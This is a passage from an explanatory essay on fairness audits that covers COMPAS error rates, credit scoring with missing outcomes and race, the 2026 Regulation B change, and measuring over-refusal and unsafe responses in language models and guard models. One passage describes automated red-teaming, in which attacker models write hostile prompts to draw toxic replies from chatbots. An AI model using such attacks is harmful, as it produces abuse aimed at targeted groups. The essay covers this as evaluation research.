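Each group therefore lies on a straight line through the origin on a graph of $b$ against $a$, with a slope set by its base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates meet only at the origin, where both errors are zero. A score can stay calibrated and equalise just one kind of error, but Pleiss and colleagues show that the best way to do this is to pick people at random from the group with the lower error and replace their scores with the group average, which few courts would accept.

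Neither exception applied in Broward County, where the recorded base rates differed by 12 percentage points and the COMPAS risk bands put a random pair of defendants in the right order only about 64% of the time. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, for example by giving everybody the same useless score, but they don't guarantee that an informative score will meet them.

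### Which measure matters

Mathematics cannot determine which standard a court should prefer. Defendants who are not going to reoffend care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the score will flag them anyway. When a judge sees a flag, the relevant measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that the flag is correct.

To show the effect on defendants, Chouldechova considers a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives every flagged defendant the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. If the two penalties differ by 12 months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who do not, which is 12 months times the 21-point gap in false positive rates. Among those who do reoffend, the difference would be 2.4 months. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap in false positive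 rates. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrong flag were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. But the harm depends on what a flag leads to. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, so a flag may be a benefit there.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject the comparison of error rates altogether. They argue that a decision is fair if it holds everyone to the same threshold of risk, and that error rates will generally differ between groups even then. Suppose a court knows each person's true risk of reoffending, which is either 20% or 60%, and detains anyone above 50%. In one group of 100 people, 50 are at each level. The court detains 20 of the 60 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 33%. In another group of 100, 80 people are at the lower risk and 20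 at the higher. The court detains 8 of the 72 who would not have reoffended, a rate of 11%. The first group's false positive rate is three times the second's, even though the risk estimates were correct and the court applied the same threshold to both groups.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court discriminates depends on how it treats people at the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. The same problem undermines Northpointe's defence. If the riskier people in the second group had a 90% risk, flags would be correct 90% of the time there and 60% in the first group, again with no discrimination. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing the success rates of decisions across groups could be misleading in practice too (*The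 Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, 2016).

Forcing error rates to match can also cause harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for the Broward defendants and assumed that the best policy was to detain anyone above 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would move the cutoff to 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the argument only works this way round.) The court would then detain some white defendants who posed little risk and release some Black defendants who posed more. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the resulting harm. A developer could also equalise the rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse. In the Broward data, the rates match once those predictions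 are barely better than chance. The false positive rate for Black defendants would also fall if police arrested many more low-risk Black people whom courts then released, because these arrests would add to the number of people correctly rated low risk.

These arguments show that unequal error rates do not prove discrimination, but they don't show that COMPAS is fair, because they hold only if the risk estimates are good. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a calibrated score can discriminate by leaving out information. If an official gave every white defendant the average risk for white defendants, and that average was below the threshold for detention, the scores would remain calibrated and the court would detain no white defendants. A gap in error rates is a reason to look for the cause, which might be a difference in risk, a badly built score or a faulty record of who reoffended.

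### Rearrest is not reoffending

ProPublica had a recorded outcome and a recorded race for each defendant in its table, whereas auditors of credit scoring often lack one or both. But the comparisons so far count a new arrest as a new crime, and an arrest also depends on what the police do. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people in the "no new arrest" row had probably committed a new crime.

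Police seem to miss people who commit minor offences more often in some groups than in others, which makes comparisons between groups less reliable. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. By contrast, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that the racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that in arrest data. It adds that this doesn't establish that the same offence is equally likely to lead to an arrest whoever commits it.

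Some researchers therefore prefer to predict arrests for violence, because they expect those labels to be more accurate. ProPublica still found a gap in COMPAS's separate violence score, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

Fogliato and colleagues calculated how much undetected reoffending could change the results of the original audit. They assumed that the true reoffending rate was 51% in both groups, and that the recorded rates differed only because police never caught some white reoffenders. In ProPublica's table, that means about 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had in fact reoffended. Nobody knows how COMPAS had rated those 296. If it had flagged all of them, the true false positive rate for white defendants would be 4%, and if it had flagged none, 29%. Both are well below the 45% for Black defendants. The false negative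 rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, still above the 28% for Black defendants.

Under this assumption the base rates are equal and the error rates still differ, which counts against the view that unequal base rates explain the gaps. Predictive parity could also fail. If COMPAS had flagged the hidden offenders as often as the known ones, 77% of flagged white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. This calculation is hypothetical, since it assumes that police caught every Black reoffender and never arrested an innocent person. But it shows that the developer's defence and ProPublica's accusation both rely on labels that neither side could check.

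*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on whom police arrest, so critics of ProPublica have no basis for assuming that the groups' true base rates differ. Without reliable data, however, there is no basis for assuming equal base rates either. The paper also disputes the claim that fairness must reduce accuracy, since a constraint that makes a score worse at predicting rearrest may leave it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime. This argument seems right, though limited.

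Most tests of racial bias in criminal risk scores still treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler's 2024 review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*. Little research has tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce. Better estimates of unrecorded crime would help, and Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) have proposed a method for producing them.

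## How credit scoring is audited when outcomes and race are missing

A bank that turns down a loan application rarely learns whether the applicant would have repaid. It often doesn't know the applicant's race either, because US law generally forbids lenders to ask, with exceptions that include home mortgages. An auditor therefore has to estimate outcomes and race, which ProPublica could look up, and errors in those estimates can make a lender look fairer or less fair than it is.

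### The steps of an audit

Fair-lending audits in the United States follow a legal doctrine called disparate impact, under which a policy can be illegal because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended that and the policy never mentions the group. Until July 2026 the doctrine was part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, reproduces the old official commentary. Under that commentary, a policy with a disproportionate effect could break the law unless it served a genuine business purpose and the lender had no reasonable, less discriminatory way to serve that purpose "as well". An audit works through the parts of that test in order.

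It starts with approval rates. Say a lender approves 540 of 1,000 Black applicants (54%) and 1,500 of 2,000 white applicants (75%). The adverse impact ratio is the first rate divided by the second:

$$\frac{0.54}{0.75} = 0.72$$

Auditors often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This threshold, the "four-fifths rule", is a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring. The result depends on whether auditors compare approvals or rejections. A lender that approves 96% of Black applicants and 99% of white applicants has an approval ratio of 0.97, yet it rejects Black applicants four times as often.

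A low ratio may reflect differences in income or debt between the two groups, so the auditor also checks whether the credit score predicts repayment, and whether it does so equally well in each group. One check is calibration, as in the COMPAS dispute but with default in place of rearrest. Another is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random borrower who defaulted. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. An auditor needs both checks because a score that exaggerated every Black applicant's risk by the same amount would still rank them in the same order, so its AUC for them would not change.

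The last step is a search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender about as well with a smaller gap in approvals. The lender trains many versions of its model, dropping some variables or changing their weights, and compares them on applicants whose data it did not use for training. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | AUC | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
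|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.780 | 54% | 75% | 0.72 |
| Alternative A | 0.778 | 60% | 74% | 0.81 |
| Alternative B | 0.740 | 66% | 73% | 0.90 |

Alternative A is hard to dispute. Whether B performs "as well" is a matter of judgement, and the old commentary gave no figure for how much accuracy a lender had to give up. A lender that tries hundreds of models will also find a few that look good by luck, so the one it chooses needs a second test on applicants who weren't in the first. A deeper problem is that the AUC column relies on repayment records, which exist only for people the lender approved, while an alternative model would approve some of the people the lender rejected.

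### Rejected applicants have no repayment record

Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision under audit determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those borrowers default while 665 repay. The share of creditworthy applicants it wrongly rejected depends on how many of the 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted. If none would have, the share is 300 out of 965, or 31%. If 40% would have, it is 180 out of 845, or 21%, and if all would have, it is zero. Two groups could therefore have identical records among approved borrowers but very different rates of wrongful rejection. ProPublica could fill in all four cells of its table for COMPAS, but a lender can fill in only the two for people it approved.

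The simplest approach is to test the score only on approved applicants. These applicants mostly have high scores, so the test covers only part of the score's range, and that part can differ between groups.

Another response is to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. The usual version assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same credit record. This fails if the lender knew something that the record leaves out. If loan officers turned people down because they had just lost their jobs, the rejected applicants were riskier than approved applicants with the same record. If the officers were prejudiced, those they rejected may have been safer. The method could therefore overstate repayment among rejected applicants in one group and understate it in another.

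Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found two better ways to fill in the missing data for US mortgages. They used TransUnion credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers from 2009 to 2017, and tested a widely used commercial credit score, VantageScore 3.0. They identified applications from mortgage lenders' inquiries to the credit bureau, and counted an application as rejected if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, even if the applicant had changed their mind about buying a house.

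Blattner and Nelson first looked at whether each applicant fell behind on other debts, such as a credit card or car loan, in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan on their credit reports. Blattner and Nelson counted payments at least 90 days late, because many people miss one card payment but never miss a mortgage payment, while a very strict definition overlooks some people who would default on a mortgage. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to mortgage default. They had to assume that the relationship also holds for rejected applicants, which they could not check directly.

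The second method uses the timing of bank exams. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators examine whether banks are meeting the credit needs of their local communities, and banks lend more just before these exams. Some borrowers therefore get a mortgage only because an exam is near, and their repayment shows how people just below the usual cutoff would have repaid. If a bank's screening were worthless, these marginal borrowers would default as often as the average borrower, so the difference between the two rates shows how much the bank learns from screening. The method works only if the timing of exams affects who gets a loan and doesn't affect repayment in any other way. It also provides little information about applicants far below the cutoff. For them, Blattner and Nelson relied on a mathematical model in which both true risk and the errors in the score follow bell curves.

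A lender could avoid most of these assumptions by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject, but it would have to bear the losses.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Where lenders do not record race, auditors commonly estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines what a surname suggests with what an address suggests. Write $P(r \mid s)$ for the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to race $r$, and $P(g \mid r)$ for the share of people of race $r$ who live in area $g$. The probability that an applicant belongs to race $r$ is then

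$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

In an example with only two groups, 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's census block is home to 20 of every million Black residents of the country and 5 of every million white residents. Multiplying gives 0.40 × 20 = 8 for Black and 0.60 × 5 = 3 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 8/11, or 73%, up from 40% based on surname alone. The formula uses the share of each group that lives in the block rather than the block's racial make-up because the surname percentages already reflect the size of each group.

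The calculation assumes that among people of one race, a surname carries no information about where they live, which is not always true. A Black woman who takes a white husband's surname may also live in a whiter neighbourhood, and then both her surname and her address make her seem more likely to be white.

Blattner and Nelson used a variant of this method. They estimated race from the sequence of letters in a person's name, using a model built on voter registration data, and updated the estimate with the person's census block in 2000 and then again with the 2010 address. They assigned each person to the most probable category and merged all racial and ethnic minorities into one group. To check the result, they matched about 40 million loans to federal mortgage records in which borrowers state their own race, and found that estimated and stated race were highly correlated. But they could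 use the public records to match only loans that lenders had made, so the check on race also leaves out rejected applicants.

Even a fairly accurate estimate of race can distort a measured gap, and it can do so in either direction. Suppose a lender really approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. Of the people whom the auditor labels Black, 80% are Black and 20% are white. Of those labelled white, 5% are Black. If the mistakes have nothing to do with approval, the auditor will measure these rates:

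- labelled Black: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 80% = 64%
- labelled white: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

Mistakes in estimating race that are related to approval can make the measured gap larger than the true one. Imagine 200 Black applicants, half of them in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the lender approves 50%, and half elsewhere, where it approves 70%. All 800 white applicants live elsewhere, and the lender approves 80% of them. The true gap is again 20 points. If the auditor estimates race mainly from address, everyone in the mostly Black neighbourhoods is labelled "Black" and everyone else "white". The measured approval rates are then 50% and 79%, a gap of 29 points, because the "Black" label covers only the Black applicants with the lower approval rate.

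Some auditors count each person fractionally instead of assigning them one race, so the applicant above would count as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. This makes fuller use of the estimates, but it can hide discrimination completely. In a neighbourhood where every applicant has a 50% probability of being Black, the method assigns both groups the same approval rate, even if the lender approved every white applicant and no Black ones. Without self-reported race for at least a sample of applicants, an auditor cannot tell which of these errors is affecting the audit.

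### When a score is noisier for some groups

Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore predicted default less accurately for minority applicants than for others, and for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for applicants with higher incomes. The table gives each shortfall relative to the comparison group. R² is the share of variation in default risk that the score accounts for.

| Measure | Minority applicants | Low-income applicants |
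|---|---|---|
| AUC, using defaults on other loans | 7% lower | 9% lower |
| R², using defaults on other loans | 18% lower | 16% lower |
| AUC, from the model of lending built on exam timing | 5% lower | 10% lower |

The results were essentially the same in a sample with equal numbers from each group, so the small size of the minority group does not explain them. The two methods of filling in missing outcomes have different weak points, which makes their rough agreement reassuring. But both use the same estimates of race and income, so any error in those estimates would affect both.

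Noise can also mislead an auditor who checks calibration. Default rates differed between groups at the same VantageScore, which people often read as a sign of systematic bias in the score. Blattner and Nelson's simulations produced the same pattern from random noise alone when the groups' underlying default risks differed.

A score may be noisier for some groups for two broad reasons, which call for different remedies. The model may fit those groups badly, for instance because the law forbids using race or because most of the training data comes from the majority. Or the credit reports may contain less information about some people. Blattner and Nelson tested the first explanation by building their own models from 219 items in the credit reports of 364,979 mortgage applicants, about 23% of them from minorities. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight in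 training had little effect on the difference in accuracy, whether they used a simple statistical model or more flexible machine learning.

The second explanation had more support. Disadvantaged applicants more often had thin files, with few loans or a short history, and more often had past defaults or only one type of loan. These differences accounted for about half of the accuracy gap. The other half was mostly among people with no recorded defaults. Blattner and Nelson attribute it partly to lenders who do not report missed payments to the bureaus, and partly to financial shocks that are harder to predict for some groups. Their evidence against the first explanation is stronger than their account of this remaining half. That evidence concerns accuracy. It doesn't show that searching for a less discriminatory alternative is pointless, because the purpose of such a search is to reduce the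 gap in approvals.

A noisy score can cost a group loans even if the group is just as creditworthy. A sensible lender discounts an unreliable score by moving its estimate of the applicant towards the average. If true creditworthiness has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the error in the score has standard deviation $\tau$, the lender's best estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(\text{score} - \mu)$$

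In a hypothetical example, two groups' true creditworthiness averages 600 points with a standard deviation of 50, and a lender wants applicants whose true figure is at least 650. The credit score's error has a standard deviation of 25 in the first group and 55 in the second, which is 2.2 times as large, the ratio Blattner and Nelson estimated between minority and other applicants. The lender estimates that an applicant who scores 670 has a true figure of 656 in the first group and approves the loan, but estimates 632 in the second and rejects it. Overall, it approves 13% of the first group and 7% of the second, although 16% of each group truly meet its standard. The effect reverses if the standard is below the group average, because noisier scores pull the lender's estimates closer to that average. The size and direction of the effect in a real market therefore have to be measured from data.

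For US mortgages, Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the score equally precise for both groups would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would come from fewer rejections of people to whom lending made economic sense. The estimate holds each group's true default risk fixed and leaves out interest rates. It also assumes the lender knows how precise each applicant's score is. A real lender can see that a file contains little credit history but is not allowed to discount a score because of race. Because better algorithms barely helped, equal precision would require information that credit reports do not contain. Refusing loans can prolong this shortage of information, because rejected applicants have fewer loans on their reports the next time they apply.

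### The 2026 credit rule

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" (the effects test is another name for disparate impact). A claim under Regulation B now requires proof that a lender intended to treat groups differently. A lender still may not deliberately use neutral criteria as stand-ins for race or another protected characteristic.

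In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its reasoning on the text of the statute. The Act forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on grounds such as race or sex, and does not mention effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws on employment, age discrimination and housing after examining the wording of each, but it has never ruled on such claims in credit. When the Federal Reserve Board added the effects test to the regulation in 1977, it relied solely on congressional committee reports. The rule also follows a 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

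Those committee reports are a problem for the CFPB. The Senate's 1976 report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". NCLC adds that Congress later amended the Act several times without limiting the effects test, and that the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies endorsed it in 1994. The CFPB itself took the same view in an earlier bulletin. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

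But NCLC overstates the case when it describes 50 years of consistent judicial support. In 2005 one federal appeals court only assumed that the Act allowed such claims, and in 2006 the appeals court for the District of Columbia declined to express an opinion. The question is still unsettled, and the CFPB cannot settle it alone, because under a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

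Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first in the District of Columbia on 27 May. The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a non-profit, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Both companies help lenders comply with fair-lending law, so they have a commercial stake in the demand for audits. The plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to the statute. They also challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the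 case proceeds.

Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reported that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. NCLC is among the plaintiffs' lawyers, so its account of the rule comes from counsel for one side. That day, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing.

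Disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows such claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them, but a department cannot undo a Supreme Court ruling. Disparate-impact claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans depend on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

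New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact regulation in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's objections. The association says that the regulation lets a challenger measure a disparity with national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that the challenger need not show the disparity to be large or statistically meaningful. It also says that a home lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that lenders could protect themselves only by considering race, which federal law forbids.

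The complaint about census figures has some statistical merit, because a lender's applicants can differ greatly from the surrounding population, and a gap calculated from census data may not exist among them. But data on the applicants can also mislead if the lender's marketing or branch locations kept some people from applying. No judge had ruled on the association's claims when Romero reported them.

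## Applying error-rate audits to language models

An auditor can reuse the table ProPublica filled in for COMPAS by treating a refusal as the prediction and the harmfulness of the request as the outcome. For a guard model, the prediction is a flag instead of a refusal.

| | Model answers, or guard passes | Model refuses, or guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Correct | False positive (over-refusal) |
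| Harmful request | False negative (unsafe response) | Correct |

The over-refusal rate is then the false positive rate, and the share of harmful requests that the model answers is the false negative rate. On a test set of only harmful prompts, the false negative rate equals the unsafe-response rate. On a mixed set, the unsafe-response rate is lower because the harmless prompts also count in the total.

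Unlike a bank, which can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, a tester can read a refused request and judge whether it was harmful. The tester can therefore fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix.

That judgement depends on whose policy the tester applies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 against each other, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 against them. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property. Switching policies would change how many requests in each group count as truly harmful, and therefore both error rates.

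### A guard model and two groups

Suppose a guard model has a precision (another name for positive predictive value) of 80% in two groups of users. It also misses 20% of harmful requests in both groups. In the first group 10% of requests are harmful, and in the second 2% are. For 10,000 requests from each group, the counts are:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 200 |
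| Harmful requests flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Harmless requests | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 200 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The guard model satisfies predictive parity and has equal false negative rates, yet it blocks a harmless request from the first group more than five times as often as one from the second. This follows from the identity Chouldechova derived for risk scores. If the developer instead matched the second group's error rates to the first group's, the guard would wrongly flag about 218 harmless requests from the second group and correctly flag 160 harmful ones, so only 42% of the flags in that group would be correct.

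As in the COMPAS dispute, which of these matters more depends on what happens after a flag. If the company suspends flagged accounts, a precision of 42% would mean suspending more innocent users than guilty ones.

### The share of harmful prompts is the designer's choice

In Broward County, the base rate came from the defendants. In a safety test set, it comes from whoever built the set. Take a guard model with a 20% false negative rate and a 2.2% false positive rate, and vary only the share of harmful requests:

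| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 2% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% |

A developer who tests a guard model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts could truthfully report 97% precision even if the model's flags are nearly always wrong in deployment, which can happen if harmful prompts are rare there. Similarly, if the test set has the same share of harmful prompts for every group, the model can show predictive parity (equal precision across groups) on the test set while its precision differs widely between groups in deployment.

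The two error rates don't depend on the harmful share, so they carry over better, but they do depend on which harmful and harmless prompts the designer picked. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, although both raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. *Safety-Flag* notes that guard models can miss more when content falls outside what their documentation covers. A general-purpose model missed a harmful item saying that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The item contains no slur, and a test set built around slurs would give the same model a lower false negative rate.

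Refusal rates that combine harmful and harmless prompts are the easiest to misread. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that groups appear with different frequency in the toxic and benign parts of benchmarks. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are harmful and 40% of those about another, the model will refuse 73% of the first set and 39% of the second, solely because the mix of prompts differs.

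### Where the comparison with risk scores breaks down

A COMPAS score led to a yes-or-no prediction, but a language model writes text, which may answer only part of a question or give general advice without the dangerous details. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore sorts replies into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also counts a request for clarification as a refusal, because the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

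The choice of what counts as a refusal can create or remove a gap between groups. Suppose a model fully refuses four in every 100 harmless requests from each of two groups, and partly refuses another ten from the first group and two from the second. The over-refusal rate is 4% for both groups if only full refusals count, but 14% and 6% if partial refusals count too.

Developers have also moved away from treating refusal as the safe response. OpenAI trained GPT-5 using what it calls safe-completions, a method based on the content of the output instead of whether the model refused. Accordingly, the main measure in the safety tests for GPT-6 Astra is a "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. A model can score well by answering the harmless part of a harmful request. An auditor should therefore count unsafe outputs, rather than failures to refuse,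 as false negatives.

The four-cell table also doesn't record how severe each harm is. It counts an insulting joke and working instructions for a weapon as one false negative each, so two groups can have equal false negative rates even if the answers one group receives are much more dangerous. Auditors can report severe failures separately, but they then have fewer failures to compare.

When auditing conversations, the auditor must also decide whether to count individual messages or whole conversations. For its simulated mental-health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If 99% of the model's messages are safe and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe message is 5% in a conversation with five model messages and 18% in one with 20. A group that has longer conversations with the model would therefore face more failures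 per conversation, even at the same failure rate per message. OpenAI also tests conversations in which no single message reveals a harmful intent but the whole exchange does. An auditor who labeled each message separately would mark every one of those requests as harmless.

The right answer can also depend on who is asking. Under OpenAI's protections for teenagers, a request about age-restricted goods that is harmless from an adult may count as harmful from a 15-year-old. A wrong guess about age can therefore mislabel the request as harmful or harmless, as well as put it in the wrong age group. Testers have no record of most other characteristics, and guessing them from names or addresses would introduce the errors that affect estimates of race in credit audits.

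### Four tests that gave misleading results

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) uses four case studies to show how a reasonable-looking fairness test can approve the wrong model. The models are old and mostly small. The candidates for deployment came from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the sizes of the gaps the paper reports are no guide to current systems. The weaknesses in the tests could still affect a model of any age.

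**Résumé summaries.** GPT-4o wrote 250 résumés for a social worker's job in New York, based on random traits that did not include race, religion or language. The researchers gave each résumé four names, typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants, for a total of 1,000. Five models then summarised them. The fairness test used ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, here written by the larger Llama-3-70B. Every model's ROUGE scores differed by less than 0.02 between groups. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer might well have chosen it.

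Llama-3-70B then scored each summary from 1 to 10, and applicants who scored 9 or 10 got an interview. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, the interview rate for white applicants was about 5 percentage points higher than for Black or Hispanic applicants with the same résumés. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 points. To test where the bias came from, Llama-2-7B was made to summarise résumés without names, and the names were added afterwards. The gap fell from 5.2 points to 2, which suggests that the summaries caused most of it.

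In one pair of summaries written by Qwen2-7B, the one for "Diego Hernandez" matched the reference better than the one for "John Harris" (0.42 against 0.33), but it was shorter and left out the word "compassionate", and only Harris got an interview. Gemma-2-2B scored better than Llama-2-7B on measures suited to the job, such as the tone and length of the summary and words suggesting emotional intelligence.

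The evidence for the size of the gap is weak. With 250 résumés per group, 5.2 percentage points is only 13 interviews and 2 points is five, and picking the largest gap among four groups makes a chance result more likely. The mismatch between the two measures is more convincing, because overlapping words don't guarantee that a reader will see two applicants in the same way.

In automated red-teaming, one language model writes prompts meant to make another misbehave, and the choice of attacker can change which model looks safest. Zollo and colleagues had seven attacking models each write 1,000 hostile questions about an unnamed group, inserted "women" as the group, and put the questions to four chatbots. An attack succeeded if a classifier gave any sentence of the reply a toxicity score of at least 0.2. Llama-3-8B looked the least safe of the four chatbots across all seven attackers, but the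 safest when Mistral-7B was the only attacker.

The instructions also allowed the chatbots to be negative, so the success rates don't describe ordinary use. The test covered only women, so it ranks models by how often they produce toxic text about women but can't show whether the models treat women worse than men.

**Earlier messages.** The next test inserted "homosexual" into the questions and placed zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges before each one, drawn from a set of school mathematics problems or a set of medical questions. Gemma-2-2B gave toxic replies more often than Gemma-2-9B when nothing came before the question, but Gemma-2-9B was consistently worse after earlier exchanges. Gemma-2-9B had also written the answers in those exchanges, so it was continuing from its own text and Gemma-2-2B was not, which may partly explain the change in ranking. This test used a different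 toxicity cutoff, 0.5, so its success rates aren't comparable with those in the previous test.

**User settings.** The last study tested Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, at different values of its guidance scale, a setting that users can change. The researchers generated 128 images for each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic woman, and used a classifier to score the images for sexual content. At a guidance scale of 3, scores were similar for all four groups. As the scale increased, scores rose quickly for Hispanic women and changed little for the others, and from 7 upwards the difference was very large. A developer who tested only at 3 would have found almost no disparity.

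A developer could pick the favourable version of any of these tests, deliberately or not. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several attackers and testing under conditions close to deployment. This helps, but it also gives a developer more results to choose from unless the developer commits in advance to reporting all of them.

### Changing only the name

The résumé study used paired testing, in which a tester sends the same request more than once and changes only a name, a stated identity or the dialect. Since everything else stays the same, a consistent difference in the responses must come from the detail that changed. Social scientists used the method long before chatbots existed. In a 2004 experiment, economists sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

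Comparing sentences that differ only in the identity mentioned removes the effect of an uneven mix of prompts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that a model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people in a benchmark, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. In the paired comparison, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the benchmark included such items for only some groups, so the mix of items explains much of the original gap. But people who use reclaimed slurs would still have their posts flagged, and the paired comparison leaves out this real disadvantage.

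OpenAI made the largest early use of paired testing on real chatbot requests. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards people whom a system ranks or judges. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, usually because its memory feature had stored it. The researchers took the first message from real chats, had a model answer it with different names for the user, and compared the answers. They could not replay whole conversations because a different first answer would have led the user to write something else.

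The study covered six models, names associated with two genders and four races, and 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written up to January 2024. GPT-4o was the automated judge. It labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype when the researchers specified which group had received each answer, so they hid the groups and had it identify which answer, if either, would fit a stereotype of women and which would fit one of men.

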